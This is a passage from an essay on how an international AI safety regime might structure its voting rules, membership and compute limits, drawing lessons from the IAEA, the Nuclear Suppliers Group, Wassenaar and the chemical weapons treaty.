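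Rivals can want the same thing from a regime even when they are on bad terms. In November 2026 the United States, China and Russia agreed to talks on preventing nuclear proliferation, according to Business Standard's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy'* (2026). Trump complained the next day about the pace of China's nuclear buildup.

### Voting rules for an AI club

A rough calculation shows that, under consensus, admitting one rival can block more proposals than admitting dozens of like-minded members. Suppose each of seven like-minded members has a 1% chance of objecting to any proposal, independently of the others. A proposal would then pass 93% of the time. With 48 such members, it would pass 62% of the time. If the original seven instead admitted one rival that objected to half of all proposals, a proposal would pass 47% of the time.

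Majority voting prevents a single member from blocking a decision, and rival powers do belong to bodies that use it. The IAEA's board has 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for countries elected by the wider membership (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). In 2006 the board voted by 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and any one of them could have stopped the report under consensus. In 2021 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia and China voted against the suspension but stayed in the treaty.

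Those votes punished smaller states. It is much harder to find a case where a majority imposed new limits on a great power's own programme and the great power obeyed. The agreements that cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals left disputes to a joint commission in which both sides had to agree. An AI club could therefore use majority votes to rule on breaches, admit smaller states and choose a chair, but new limits on a member's own laboratories would still need that member's consent.

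The club could also write the European response to Russia's veto into its rules. Two-thirds of the members could adopt a new test or export control for themselves, and a state that disagreed could opt out but would lose any benefit attached to the measure. Such a rule would have spared the Europeans some of their three years of improvising. It would help less if China opted out of a measure against a danger that Chinese laboratories could create on their own.

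Consultation without a vote worked better for the NSG's members than for India. The members tightened the rule on enrichment in 2011, although India had been entitled to consultation for almost three years, and India did not withdraw its own commitments. But the Indian government still complains that it is "not privy" to the group's discussions. Observer status would give an outside power somewhat more. The European Commission, an observer in the NSG, attends meetings without being a member. China might accept observer status in an AI safety regime for a year or two, while both sides learned how useful the meetings were. It would be unlikely to accept permanent rules that it could only comment on, especially now that it has its own international AI organisation.

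Limiting a rival's vote to technical standards may not prevent deadlock. Technical work has survived the deadlock in both groups, but Russia's vetoes in Wassenaar also concerned entries on a technical list. Members agreed easily about parachutes but disagreed when an entry would have restricted technology that Russia cared about. Hibbs warned in 2017 that suppliers might come to see proposed list entries as attempts to punish their industries. In AI, the useful distinction is probably between measuring and restricting. A rival could vote on how to count a training run's operations or how to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, but not on the result at which a developer has to stop.

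A regime could also let a new member vote only after a period of good conduct, but conduct in that period is a poor predictor of how the state will vote later. Even a five-year wait would have been too short for China in the NSG, because the disputed reactor sales came to light in 2010, six years after it joined. Russia had belonged to Wassenaar for 26 years before its current vetoes began.

A vote could work better as a reward. If the NSG had offered India a vote in return for a strong Additional Protocol, it would still have had something to bargain with after it opened nuclear trade. An AI club could likewise supply chips when an outside power opens its first data centres, and give it a vote only when inspectors have accounted for nearly all of its chips. India has learned from ten years of waiting that meeting other countries' conditions may not be enough. To make its offer credible,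 the club would have to promise that the vote would follow automatically. It would also have to let members suspend the vote for a confirmed breach without the offender's agreement.

Deadlock would do more damage to an AI club than it has done to the NSG, because members would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute as methods improved. Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a rival blocked every change to a limit of 10²⁶ operations, after three years developers could legally train models that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

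The club could reverse this by having the limit fall by a set amount each year unless members agreed by consensus to keep or raise it. A veto would then leave the stricter limit in place, just as the consensus rule now keeps India from undoing the NSG's 2011 restriction. All members' laboratories, including the founders', would have to meet the lower limit on the same day, and the founders might be the first to ask for a delay.
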